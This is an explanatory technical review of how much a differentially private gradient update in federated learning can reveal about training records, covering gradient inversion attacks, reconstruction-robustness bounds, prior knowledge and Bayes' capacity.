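# Measuring How Much Training Data a Differentially Private Gradient Update Can Reveal

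## How one noisy gradient update reveals training data

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records while limiting how much training reveals about any one of them. Each step of ordinary training takes a batch of records and computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each model parameter, the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. The step then moves the parameters a small amount in the opposite direction. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Practitioners report the resulting protection as two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta).

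Neither number directly measures how accurately someone who sees the noisy gradient could reconstruct a record used to compute it. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that this matters most when everybody already knows that a person is in the dataset and only the content of their record is secret, or when the model is accurate enough to be useful only at a large ε.

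### Federated learning and the curious server

Outsiders routinely see gradients in federated learning, where many users train one shared model without sharing their data. The simplest version, FedSGD, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A central server sends out the current parameters, each participating client returns the average gradient over its own data, and the server combines the gradients and takes one step. In a common variant, federated averaging, each client takes several steps locally and returns only the net result.

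The attacker is usually whoever runs the server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) studies an honest-but-curious server, whose operator may store and analyse each user's update separately but may not change the model's architecture or send false parameters. A malicious server, such as the one in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), sends parameters crafted to make training data easier to recover from the returned gradients. The honest-but-curious server is the weaker attacker, but it is hard to detect because its operator follows the protocol.

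### Why a gradient can determine its input

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every entry of the input. Neuron i multiplies the input x by its weights wᵢ and adds a bias bᵢ, which gives zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. If sᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ, then by the chain rule the gradient is sᵢx for the weights and sᵢ for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

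Suppose the input is three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and sᵢ is −0.4. The client sends the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient −0.4. The attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the pixels exactly, using one neuron and without knowing the weights or the later layers. The division fails only if sᵢ is zero. Geiping and colleagues prove that a network's gradients uniquely determine its input if the network has a fully connected layer with biases, only fully connected layers come before it, and each of those layers has at least one output that affects the loss.

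Recovering a record is harder when the client sends a gradient averaged over a batch. The same division then returns a weighted mixture of the inputs, where each record's weight is its share of the neuron's total bias gradient. If two records have sᵢ values of −0.4 and −0.1, the attacker gets 0.8 of the first image plus 0.2 of the second. But many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever zᵢ is negative, and a record that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that record alone. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) builds on this by subtracting a recovered record's contribution from the gradient, which can leave only one remaining record contributing to another neuron's gradient.

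One defence is to remove the biases, so that an attacker has no bias gradient to divide by. *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) proposes this and finds that it reduces accuracy only slightly but has no visible effect on attacks that work by search. This is unsurprising for a single record, because each neuron's weight gradient is still a multiple of x and so reveals the image up to its overall brightness scale.

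Attacks that work by search need no closed formula, so they can also target image networks, which rarely begin with a fully connected layer. The attacker starts from a made-up input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the observed one. Reconstructing inputs from gradients, by any method, is called gradient inversion. Geiping and colleagues match the direction of the two gradients and ignore their length, arguing that the length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards natural-looking images by adding crude prior knowledge of what images look like.

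### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues introduced the protected version of the step in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). For a dataset of N records, it works as follows.

1. Sample a batch. In the analysis each record enters independently with probability L/N, so the batch holds L records on average.
2. For each record in the batch, compute its own gradient g, a vector of p numbers for a model with p parameters.
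3. Clip each gradient to length c: replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/c). Gradients shorter than c stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length c without changing direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to each of the p coordinates of the sum.
6. Divide by L and release the result. The model then takes a step in the opposite direction.

Clipping must come before summing, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses, because only then is there a limit on what any one record can add. Clipping the average instead would let one record dominate it. The noise is proportional to c because c is the most that one record can contribute. Some papers and libraries write the noise's standard deviation as σ rather than σc, so two reported values of σ are comparable only when they use the same convention. Otherwise the procedure has barely changed in ten years.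 *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same step, except that it divides by the actual batch size instead of the expected one.

Clipping alone does little against the attack on the fully connected layer, because it multiplies a record's whole gradient by a single factor, which cancels when the attacker divides one part of the gradient by another. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructed handwritten digits stayed easy to recognise when clients clipped their gradients but added no noise.

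Noise interferes with this reconstruction. In the three-pixel example with a batch of one, c = 1 and σ = 1, the gradient has length 0.58, so clipping leaves it unchanged. If the noise draws are 0.6, −1.1 and 0.3 for the weights and 0.9 for the bias, the client releases (0.52, −1.46, 0.10) and 0.5. Division then gives pixels of 1.04, −2.92 and 0.20, which are useless to the attacker. The attacker may still learn something about x, because every other neuron in the layer also carries a noisy copy of it, and combining the copies can reduce the effect of the noise. How much the attacker can recover depends on the noise, the number of parameters and what the attacker knew beforehand.

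### What ε and δ guarantee about one record

Call two datasets neighbours if one contains a record that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, differential privacy means that no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. If an attacker knows every other record and thinks the remaining one is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, then by Bayes' rule the output at ε = 1 can raise the attacker's belief that the record is in from 50% to at most 73%. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which allows the attacker to be nearly certain.

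The δ term lets the plain guarantee fail with a small probability, preferably below 1/N according to Abadi and colleagues. Gaussian noise requires this term. If the clipped gradient is either −1 or +1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, a released value y is e^(2y) times as likely under +1 as under −1, and this ratio has no upper limit as y grows. Very large values of y are rare, and δ accounts for the small chance that one occurs.

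Some authors define neighbours by swapping one record for another, which can move the sum of clipped gradients by 2c, whereas adding or removing a record moves it by at most c. Swapping is the more natural comparison for reconstruction, which is about which of several possible records was present. The ε reported for a finished model covers the entire run, not a single update, and accounts for the random sampling. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, batches of one hundredth of the data, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, which comes to ε ≈ 1.26. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who already knows that a certain record was in a certain batch, because that attacker faces only that step's noise.

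Detecting a record and reconstructing it are different problems, as the sizes in one experiment show. Biswas and colleagues train a small network with p = 13,700, L = 128 and, in one setting, σ = 1.23. With c = 1, the noise vector has a length of about σc√p, or 144, while one record's gradient has a length of at most 1. An attacker who knows nothing about the record must recover that gradient from noise at least 144 times as long. But an attacker who only wants to know whether a particular, known record was in the batch can measure the released sum along that record's gradient and ignore the other directions. The noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of just 1.23, not much more than the signal. So the same update can leave membership fairly exposed and still hide the record's content. Reconstruction becomes about as easy as detection, however, if the attacker has a short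 list of candidates, since picking from the list amounts to a few membership-style tests. Any measure of reconstruction therefore has to account for what the attacker already knew.

### The step as a noisy channel

The standard tool for this in information theory is a channel, a matrix with one row per secret and one column per observation. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of observing y when the secret is x, so each row sums to 1.

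For a small example, take a model with a single parameter, a batch of one, c = 1 and σ = 1. The attacker has narrowed the record down to A, B or C, whose gradients are −3, 0 and 1.5. After clipping these become −1, 0 and 1. The client adds noise and releases the result, and the attacker notes whether it is low (below −0.5), high (above 0.5) or in between. The normal distribution gives these probabilities:

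| Secret | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The attacker's prior π is the probability the attacker assigns to each possible secret before observing anything. The prior success b is the chance that the attacker's best guess is correct at that point, which is the largest entry of π. If the three records are equally likely, b = 1/3.

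After an observation the best guess is the secret with the largest product π(x)C(x, y). Posterior success is the total of those largest products, one from each column:

posterior success = Σ_y max_x π(x)C(x, y).

After one noisy update, the attacker's chance of success is (0.69 + 0.38 + 0.69)/3, or about 59%, which is 1.76 times the 33% chance before the update.

Now let the attacker think A more likely from the start, with a prior of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Multiplying each row by its prior gives these joint probabilities:

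| Secret | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.345 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.173 |

The column maxima add up to 0.64, so the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.64, a factor of only 1.28. A middle reading is more likely under B than under A, but the best guess after seeing one is still A because the prior outweighs the evidence. Compared with the earlier case, the attacker succeeds more often but has learned less from the update. It therefore matters whether a measure describes the final chance of success or the factor by which that chance grew. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) shows that the success rate privacy researchers had been computing for one-guess reconstruction attacks is exactly the final chance, or posterior success. With a uniform prior, it equals the sum of the channel's column maxima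 divided by the number of secrets. That sum, 1.76 in the example, is the channel's Bayes' capacity.

Differential privacy can also be expressed in terms of channels. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) represents a pair of neighbouring datasets as a channel with two rows, and the (ε, δ) condition limits how far the two rows may differ on any set of columns. In the table above, the largest ratio within a column is 0.69 to 0.07, so the rounded channel satisfies the condition for swapped records with δ = 0 and ε of about 2.3. But the condition compares rows two at a time and contains no prior, while posterior success depends on the prior and on all the rows together.

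Once the batch is fixed, a DP-SGD step consists of two channels in sequence. The first deterministically maps the batch to its average clipped gradient, so each row of its matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The second adds the noise. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) gives the general rule that feeding one channel's output into another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Real gradients are continuous, so densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums, but the structure is the same.

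The deterministic part of the update can also hide information about the data. Suppose the example has a fourth record, with gradient 5. It clips to 1, just as C does, so its row in the table is identical to C's and no observation can distinguish the two. With four equally likely records, the attacker's posterior success is 1.76/4, or 0.44. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the deterministic part is one-to-one, so that different batches always have different average gradients, because this is the case in which the most can leak. The assumption is reasonable for one record in a fully connected network, but it probably overestimates what an attacker can learn from a batch. The experiment with 13,700 parameters used batches of 128 images of 256 pixels each, so the attacker would observe 13,700 numbers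 and have 32,768 unknowns. A bound based on the assumption stays valid when the assumption fails, but it may then overstate the risk.

### Two different secrets

Researchers have defined the secret in two ways. Biswas and colleagues define it as the whole batch. Their attacker knows the model, the training algorithm and the batch size, and tries to recover the batch exactly. The attacker has already ruled out implausible images and treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely.

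Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an attacker who tries to reconstruct one training record and knows all the others, the training algorithm, and possibly some side information about the target. They admit that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they assume one because a defence that works against this attacker also works against anyone who knows less, and because differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker. Their attacks start from a finished model, but the idea applies directly to a single update. A batch of 128 protects the target no better than a batch of one against an informed attacker who also knows which records were in the batch, because that attacker can compute all the other clipped gradients, subtract them from the released sum, and be left with the target's clipped gradient plus noise.

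An attacker's prior success is far lower for a whole batch than for a single record. Suppose that each image in a batch of 128 could be any of 1,000 equally likely candidates. There are 10³⁸⁴ possible ordered batches, so prior success for the batch is 10⁻³⁸⁴, and an update that multiplied it by 10¹⁰⁰ would still leave the attacker almost no chance of naming the batch. For the single record, prior success is 1 in 1,000, and an update that multiplied it by 500 would make the attack succeed half the time. The leakage factors for the two secrets are therefore not directly interchangeable.

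### Exact and approximate reconstruction

So far, a reconstruction has counted as successful only if it recovers the secret exactly. That works for a password or a diagnosis code but poorly for photographs, because a picture with every pixel slightly wrong still shows the same face. Balle and colleagues give the example of a car's number plate, where legible characters breach privacy even if the background is poorly reconstructed. They conclude that how to measure error, and how low it must be for a reconstruction to count as successful, are policy questions to settle for each application.

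Experiments on images mostly use two measures. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the original and the reconstruction, so lower values mean a closer match and zero means the images are identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in the two images. It equals 1 for identical images and falls to around zero when they have no structure in common. Two reconstructions with the same MSE can have different SSIM scores. For example, making every pixel 0.1 brighter gives an MSE of 0.01, as does moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, but the random changes lower SSIM more because they disrupt the image's patterns. SSIM tends to match human judgement better, but Biswas and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of when two images are similar, and they treat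 both measures as proxies.

Reconstruction error must be compared with a baseline, just as posterior success is compared with b. If each pixel of an image is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, an attacker can achieve an MSE of 0.25 by submitting a plain grey image, without looking at any gradient. Bourne and Allison therefore divide the attacker's root expected squared error by that of the best guess from the prior alone, which under squared error is the average image. A ratio of 1 means the update did not help the attacker, and a lower ratio means the reconstruction improved on that guess.

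## The case for bounds derived from differential privacy

Several researchers argue that differential privacy limits an attacker who is choosing among many candidates, even though the (ε, δ) condition compares only two datasets at a time. They also argue that this limit is close to what the best attacks achieve. Their argument depends on using everything that differential privacy guarantees about a noisy step, much of which a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out.

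### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues first define reconstruction robustness using a prior for the target record, a measure of the error between a record and a guess, and a tolerance η. A reconstruction succeeds if its error is at most η. A training procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no informed attacker succeeds with probability above γ, whatever the other records are. The probability is over both the draw of the target from the prior and the noise.

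When approximate matches count as successes, prior success b is the largest probability, under the prior, that the target lies within η of some fixed guess. If 1,000 equally likely photographs include five near-copies of one scene, and a near-copy counts as a success, then b is 0.005 instead of 0.001.

An attacker who sees the output of training without the target succeeds with probability at most b. When δ = 0, including the target makes any output at most e^ε times as likely, so the attacker then succeeds with probability at most b·e^ε.

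Gaussian noise needs a different argument, because its likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Balle and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the ratio instead of its maximum. For an order t > 1 and neighbours d and d′, it requires

E[(Pr[M(d) = W] / Pr[M(d′) = W])^t] ≤ e^((t−1)ε),

where W is an output of M(d′). The bound on reconstruction is then

success ≤ (b·e^ε)^((t−1)/t).

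The ε in this formula depends on the order t and differs from the ε of an (ε, δ) pair. For one step of DP-SGD, with neighbours that differ by one added or removed record, it equals t/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and b = 0.001, the limit on success is 5.2% at order 2 and 2.5% at the best order, which is about 3.7.

### From detecting a record to reconstructing it

A tighter bound comes from the simpler problem of detecting whether a known record was used in training. A detector can raise a false alarm by declaring an absent record present, or it can miss a record that was used. The trade-off curve f gives the lowest possible miss rate f(α) for each false-alarm rate α. If the output reveals nothing about whether the record was used, f(α) = 1 − α, the same as random guessing. Each (ε, δ) pair that the procedure satisfies gives a lower bound on the miss rate, and the full curve combines these bounds.

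For one DP-SGD step, the curve has a simple formula. An informed attacker, who knows the batch, can subtract the other records' clipped gradients, which leaves only noise if the target was absent. If the target was present, the noise is centred on its clipped gradient, whose norm is at most c. Along that gradient, the noise has standard deviation σc, so the two possible distributions are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart.

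The best detector declares the record present when this component exceeds a threshold. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. A false-alarm rate of α requires a threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations above zero, which gives a miss rate of

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1/σ).

*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on reconstruction from this curve. It compares the real output with the output of training without the target.

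1. Take any attack and any candidate record z. Some outputs lead the attacker to a guess close enough to z. Checking whether the output is one of these is a way of detecting z.
2. Let a(z) be the probability of such an output when the target is absent. This is the detector's false-alarm rate. If z really is the target, the attack therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(a(z)).
3. An output computed without the target carries no information about it, so an attacker who sees only that output succeeds with probability at most b. The average of a(z) over the prior is therefore at most b.
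4. The function 1 − f increases and is concave, so its average over the candidates is at most its value at their average. Success is therefore at most 1 − f(b).

For one Gaussian step this becomes

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + 1/σ).

Take b = 0.001 and σ = 1. Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, adding 1 gives −2.09, and Φ(−2.09) is 0.018. An attacker with 1,000 equally likely candidates therefore names the right one at most 1.8% of the time, up from 0.1%. Other values give these limits:

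| Prior success b | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.0087% | 0.30% |

At σ = 1, the limit is 1.7 times the prior success in the first row and 87 times in the last. This multiple rises as the prior success falls, even though the final chance of success stays small.

The same step shows how loose the limit from a single (ε, δ) pair can be. Kaissis and colleagues prove that such a pair limits success to b·e^ε + δ. At σ = 1 and the customary δ of 10⁻⁵, ε is about 4.38, so the limit for b = 0.001 is 8.0%. The step also satisfies the condition with ε = 2.59 and δ = 0.005, which lowers the limit to 1.8%. Nobody would choose to report a δ that large, but this pair gives the tightest limit for this b. The trade-off curve gives the best pair for every b.

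The bound is close to the best attack's success rate when the candidates' gradients are very different from one another. If 1,000 candidates have gradients of length c that are all perpendicular, the best possible attack at σ = 1 succeeds 1.7% of the time, and the bound is 1.8%. The bound is looser for the one-parameter example with records A, B and C, where it is 72% and the attacker succeeds 59% of the time. In that example, all three gradients lie on one line, and B's gradient is zero, so including B doesn't change the output.

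The formula does not depend on the parameter count p or the batch size L, because detecting one record involves only one direction. This is an advantage when the secret is a single record. If the secret is a whole batch, the sum of clipped gradients can be as long as Lc, so the shift grows from 1/σ to L/σ. With L = 128 and σ = 1.23, the shift is 104 standard deviations, and the bound permits certain success even at the prior of 10⁻³⁸⁴ from the earlier batch example.

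### Many steps and random sampling

Kaissis and colleagues show that √T/σ replaces 1/σ in the bound if the target takes part in all T steps. An attacker who sees 100 steps at σ = 10 therefore faces the same limit as one who sees a single step at σ = 1.

Random sampling protects the target if the attacker doesn't know who was in each batch. Let q = L/N be the probability that the target enters a batch. For one step, the bound becomes a weighted average of b, with weight 1 − q, and the Gaussian limit, with weight q. With q = 0.01, b = 0.001 and σ = 1, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.12%, barely above the prior of 0.1%.

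Over many steps, the attacker doesn't know which updates include the target, and the curve no longer has a simple formula. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, compute the bound from q, T and σ without first converting them into ε. They reduce the training run to one number per step, measured in units of c. Without the target, these T numbers are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With the target, each is shifted up by 1 with probability q. The bound is the largest probability, with the target, of any set of outcomes that has probability at most b without it. This equals 1 − f(b).

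They estimate it by simulation. They draw many samples of pure noise, compute how much more likely each one would be with the target present, and sort the samples by that ratio. They then sum the ratios of the top fraction b and divide by the total number of samples. With a million samples, each of the two sources of error in the estimate stays within 0.01 with probability 0.999. That is accurate enough when b is 10%, but far too coarse when b is 0.1%.

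Kaissis and colleagues therefore replace the simulation with a series approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds even for very long training runs. In their tests, it closely matched exact numerical integration. They advise checking the approximation before relying on it as an upper bound, because it isn't guaranteed to be one.

### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

A valid bound could still greatly exaggerate the danger. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues built an attack for someone who has a shortlist of equally likely candidates and sees every noisy gradient. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from the noisy gradient and takes the inner product of the remainder with each candidate's clipped gradient. The attacker then sums each candidate's scores over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total.

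If the clipped gradients all have length c, the true candidate's score at each step averages c², with a standard deviation of σc². A wrong candidate's score averages zero if its gradient is perpendicular to the true one. The attack runs the detection test from the derivation once for each candidate on the list. When batches are random, most steps contain only noise, so the improved attack adds up only the highest qT scores for each candidate.

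The attack's success rate came close to the bound. In one experiment on handwritten digits, with ten candidates, 100 steps, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound was about 20% at q = 0.01 and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At q = 0.99 the bound was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time, so the same ε can mean different risk. Attack and bound were also very close when Hayes and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier on small colour photographs at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The earlier Rényi bound gave no protection at ε = 10 and 100.

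The gap widened as the shortlist grew and as ε increased, although the bound was still fairly tight with 1,024 candidates for ε below 10. Without a shortlist, a search attack using all the noisy gradients began to reconstruct digits well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and colour photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. The experiments therefore support the bound as a realistic estimate for attackers who have already narrowed down the possibilities. The bound also holds for other attackers, but they may fall far short of it.

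### One curve for several kinds of attack

The derivation also applies when the attacker wants something other than the whole record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) generalises it to any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the target and the output. The expected score is at most 1 − f(b), where b is now the best expected score the attacker can achieve without using the output.

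Each type of attack has its own scoring rule. In attribute inference, the attacker scores 1 for correctly guessing a single field, such as a diagnosis. In the version of re-identification used here, the attacker scores 1 for writing a description that fits the target and none of the other records. The same formula applies to reconstruction, so one trade-off curve covers all three attacks, each with its own value of b.

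A tighter bound lets a data holder add less noise for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of text, and required that no attacker's chance of reconstruction rise by more than 15 percentage points. Changing only the method of calculating the noise, from the Rényi bound to the trade-off curve, reduced the noise by about 20% and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

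The difference is also large for the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In the worst case over all possible priors, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis based on ε and δ, by 73 points under the Rényi analysis, and by 52 points under the trade-off curve.

### Several targets and uneven priors

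Real attackers often know less than the informed attacker and may target many people at once. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) allows for several unknown records, a different prior for each, and approximate matches.

Their result is easiest to follow with δ = 0. Seeing the output can multiply the odds that a guess is right by at most e^ε. Converting the odds back into a probability gives

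success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/b).

For b = 1/2 and ε = 1, this bound is 73%, whereas b·e^ε is 136%, which sets no limit. For b = 0.001 and the same ε, both formulas give 0.27%, so the improvement matters mainly when the attacker already has a good guess.

When an attacker has several targets, the number of successful reconstructions is at most the number of heads from tossing a biased coin once per target, where the formula gives the chance of heads. For 100 targets with b = 0.1 each, the expected number of successes rises from 10 to at most 23 at ε = 1. With Gaussian noise, the bound needs a correction for δ that grows with the number of targets. The bound also requires the records to be independent, so it doesn't cover cases such as relatives whose data reveal each other's.

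For a single target and a given trade-off curve, Swanberg and colleagues report substantially tighter limits than Kulynych and colleagues do. This advantage doesn't carry over directly to a DP-SGD step with a given σ, because their method defines neighbours by swapping records and so has to start from a weaker curve. At σ = 1 and b = 0.001, it gives a limit of about 13%, compared with 1.8% from the argument based on removing the target.

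In their work on uneven priors, they calculated the ε needed to keep the attacker's gain below 5% of its maximum for the most guessable secret of each type, with δ = 10⁻⁵. An ε of 17.8 is enough for a random nine-digit number. A name that an attacker could partly infer from the surrounding email needs an ε of 2.37, and a nine-digit password needs 0.25 because some people choose 123456789. Failing to extract random numbers planted in the training data is therefore weak evidence that common passwords are safe.

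They also planted 100 secrets in GPT-2's fine-tuning data, each chosen from ten possibilities. When the ten were equally likely, their bound almost matched the best possible attack on an idealised Gaussian release, but a gap remained when the priors were uneven. At ε = 10, attacks on the model itself did much worse than the idealised attack, probably because the attacker saw only the final model. The bound also covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient during training and so does not have that limitation.

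### What the attacker knows about the target

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism of reconstruction robustness in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*. They argue that the bounds fail when the attacker knows something about the particular target, and that a high success rate may be unrelated to the training data.

To test the first point, they trained a model on 1,000 handwritten digits with 100 steps of DP-SGD and gave the attacker eight equally likely candidates. The attacker's success rate stayed within the bound when the attacker knew nothing else, but exceeded it when the attacker also knew which digit the target image showed.

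For example, suppose the eight images show four different digits, two images of each. Without side knowledge, b is 1/8, and one step at σ = 1 limits success to 44%. An attacker who knows the digit can guess between its two images and be right half the time without looking at the update. The 44% limit does not apply to this attacker because its prior leaves out knowledge of the digit. With the correct b of 1/2, the limit is 84%.

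The general result of Kulynych and colleagues covers this case, because their score may depend on the target in any way, including through the attacker's side knowledge. The inequality therefore still holds if b is the success rate of the best attack that uses the side knowledge but ignores the output. But Guerra-Balboa and colleagues are right that the original definition does not account for such knowledge. Setting b to one divided by the number of candidates may badly underestimate the risk.

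Their second point is that a high success rate does not necessarily indicate privacy loss. They trained classifiers on separate data to predict people's race in census records and ethnicity in Texas hospital records from their other attributes. The classifiers were right 81% of the time for race and 73% for ethnicity, without using any output of the private mechanism. Treating those rates as a measure of privacy loss would suggest a serious leak where there was none.

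Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose measuring reconstruction advantage instead. This is the attacker's success rate when the target's record was in the training data, minus the success rate when another record drawn from the same prior replaced it. The advantage is zero for both classifiers. Subtracting b from the success rate, as Kulynych and colleagues do, also gives zero for both. This criticism is convincing, but it concerns how to interpret the success rate, and the upper bound on that rate still holds.

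Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also prove a limit on reconstruction advantage that holds whatever the attacker knows about the target. The limit is the largest change that swapping one record can make to the probability of any set of outputs, multiplied by the chance that two draws from the prior differ. For one DP-SGD step, the first factor is at most 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, or 68% at σ = 1. With 1,000 candidates and no side knowledge, this limit is far looser than the Gaussian bound, which allows a rise of 1.7 percentage points. They also derive tighter limits for attackers whose knowledge is specified. The best attack always reaches one of these limits, but computing it again requires the prior.

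### The need for a prior

All the tighter bounds require a value for b, and a data holder rarely knows what attackers know. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a study of practical attacks on differentially private systems, argues that η and γ may mean little on their own because they depend heavily on the data distribution and the measure of error. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) limits the attacker's candidates to records within a chosen distance of one another, and interpreting its guarantee also requires considering the attacker's side information.

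The noise needed to prevent reconstruction can depend heavily on the attacker's prior. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies informed attackers and measures privacy with a budget ρ, which is proportional to 1/σ² for Gaussian noise. For data with d independent entries, reconstruction becomes feasible when ρ is roughly as large as d. If the attacker knows that the data lie in a subspace with only s dimensions, the threshold falls to roughly s. If s is a hundredth of d, the data holder therefore needs about ten times as much noise to stay below the threshold.

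One reply is to take the worst case over all priors. Kulynych and colleagues do this by finding the largest possible gap between 1 − f(b) and b. For one Gaussian step, this gap is 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. At σ = 1 it is 38 percentage points, which occurs when the success rate can rise from 31% to 69%. Using the largest gap requires no assumption about the attacker, but it gives a loose bound for unlikely secrets. At b = 0.001, it allows a success rate of 38%, while the bound for that prior allows only 1.8%.

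The other reply is that an attacker's final chance of success depends on the prior, so any useful limit on it must too. Someone may choose a low b to make a release look safe, which Kulynych and colleagues call baseline gaming. They ask data holders to justify b by reference to realistic threats. Because the bound increases with b, it remains valid if b is overestimated. A data holder who is unsure whether attackers could narrow a record down to 1,000 candidates or to 100 can plan for 100. At σ = 1, this raises the limit from 1.8% to 9.2%, and the higher limit holds in either case.

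## The case for measuring worst-case leakage by Bayes' capacity

The bounds derived from differential privacy limit an attacker's final chance of success, so they need a value for the prior success b. Biswas and colleagues instead limit the factor by which an update multiplies that chance. The largest possible factor, called the channel's Bayes' capacity, depends only on the channel, so a data holder can calculate it without knowing what attackers already know. Bayes' capacity comes from quantitative information flow, a field of computer security that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Biswas and colleagues argue that it suits reconstruction better than ε.

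### One exact guess

Biswas and colleagues consider an attacker who has one guess at the exact batch and treats every plausible batch as equally likely. They justify this by pointing out that practical attacks favour realistic images, which effectively shortens the list of candidates, and by assuming that the attacker has no reason to prefer any of those that remain.

With n equally likely batches, prior success is 1/n. After each observation the attacker names the batch most likely to produce it, so posterior success is the sum of the column maxima divided by n. Dividing one by the other cancels the n:

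posterior success / prior success = Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

The right-hand side is the Bayes' capacity, which is 1.76 for the channel with records A, B and C. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) credits the formula to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, who were looking for the largest factor over all priors. The uniform prior always gives this largest factor.

### Other priors and other goals

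A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's score for guess w when the secret is x. For one exact guess, the score is 1 if w = x and 0 otherwise. For three tries, w is a set of three candidates and the score is 1 if the set contains x. For approximate reconstruction, the score can be 1 within some tolerance, or fall gradually as the error grows. The attacker's best expected gain is

V(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

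before the update, and

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

after it.

Suppose the attacker in the three-record example scores 1 for guessing the right record and 0.5 for guessing a neighbouring one. B is a neighbour of both A and C. If the records are equally likely, the best guess before the update is B, which scores 0.67 on average. After the update, the attacker guesses A on a low reading, B on a middle one and C on a high one, and scores 0.77 on average. The update therefore raises the average score by a factor of 1.16, well below 1.76.

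It can never grow by more than 1.76, whatever the prior and whatever the gain function, as long as no gain is negative. Researchers in the field call this result the miracle theorem, but its proof is short. Let m(y) be the largest entry in column y. Because the gains are non-negative, replacing every C(x, y) in the column by m(y) cannot lower the sum, so for every guess w

Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x) ≤ m(y) Σ_x π(x) g(w, x) ≤ m(y) V(π).

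This holds for the best guess too. Summing over all observations gives V(π, C) ≤ V(π) Σ_y m(y), where the right-hand side is the prior gain times the Bayes' capacity.

The theorem covers the side knowledge that was a problem for reconstruction robustness. An attacker who knows which digit an image shows starts with a higher chance of success, but that knowledge only changes the prior, so the limit on the factor by which the gradient update can multiply that chance stays the same.

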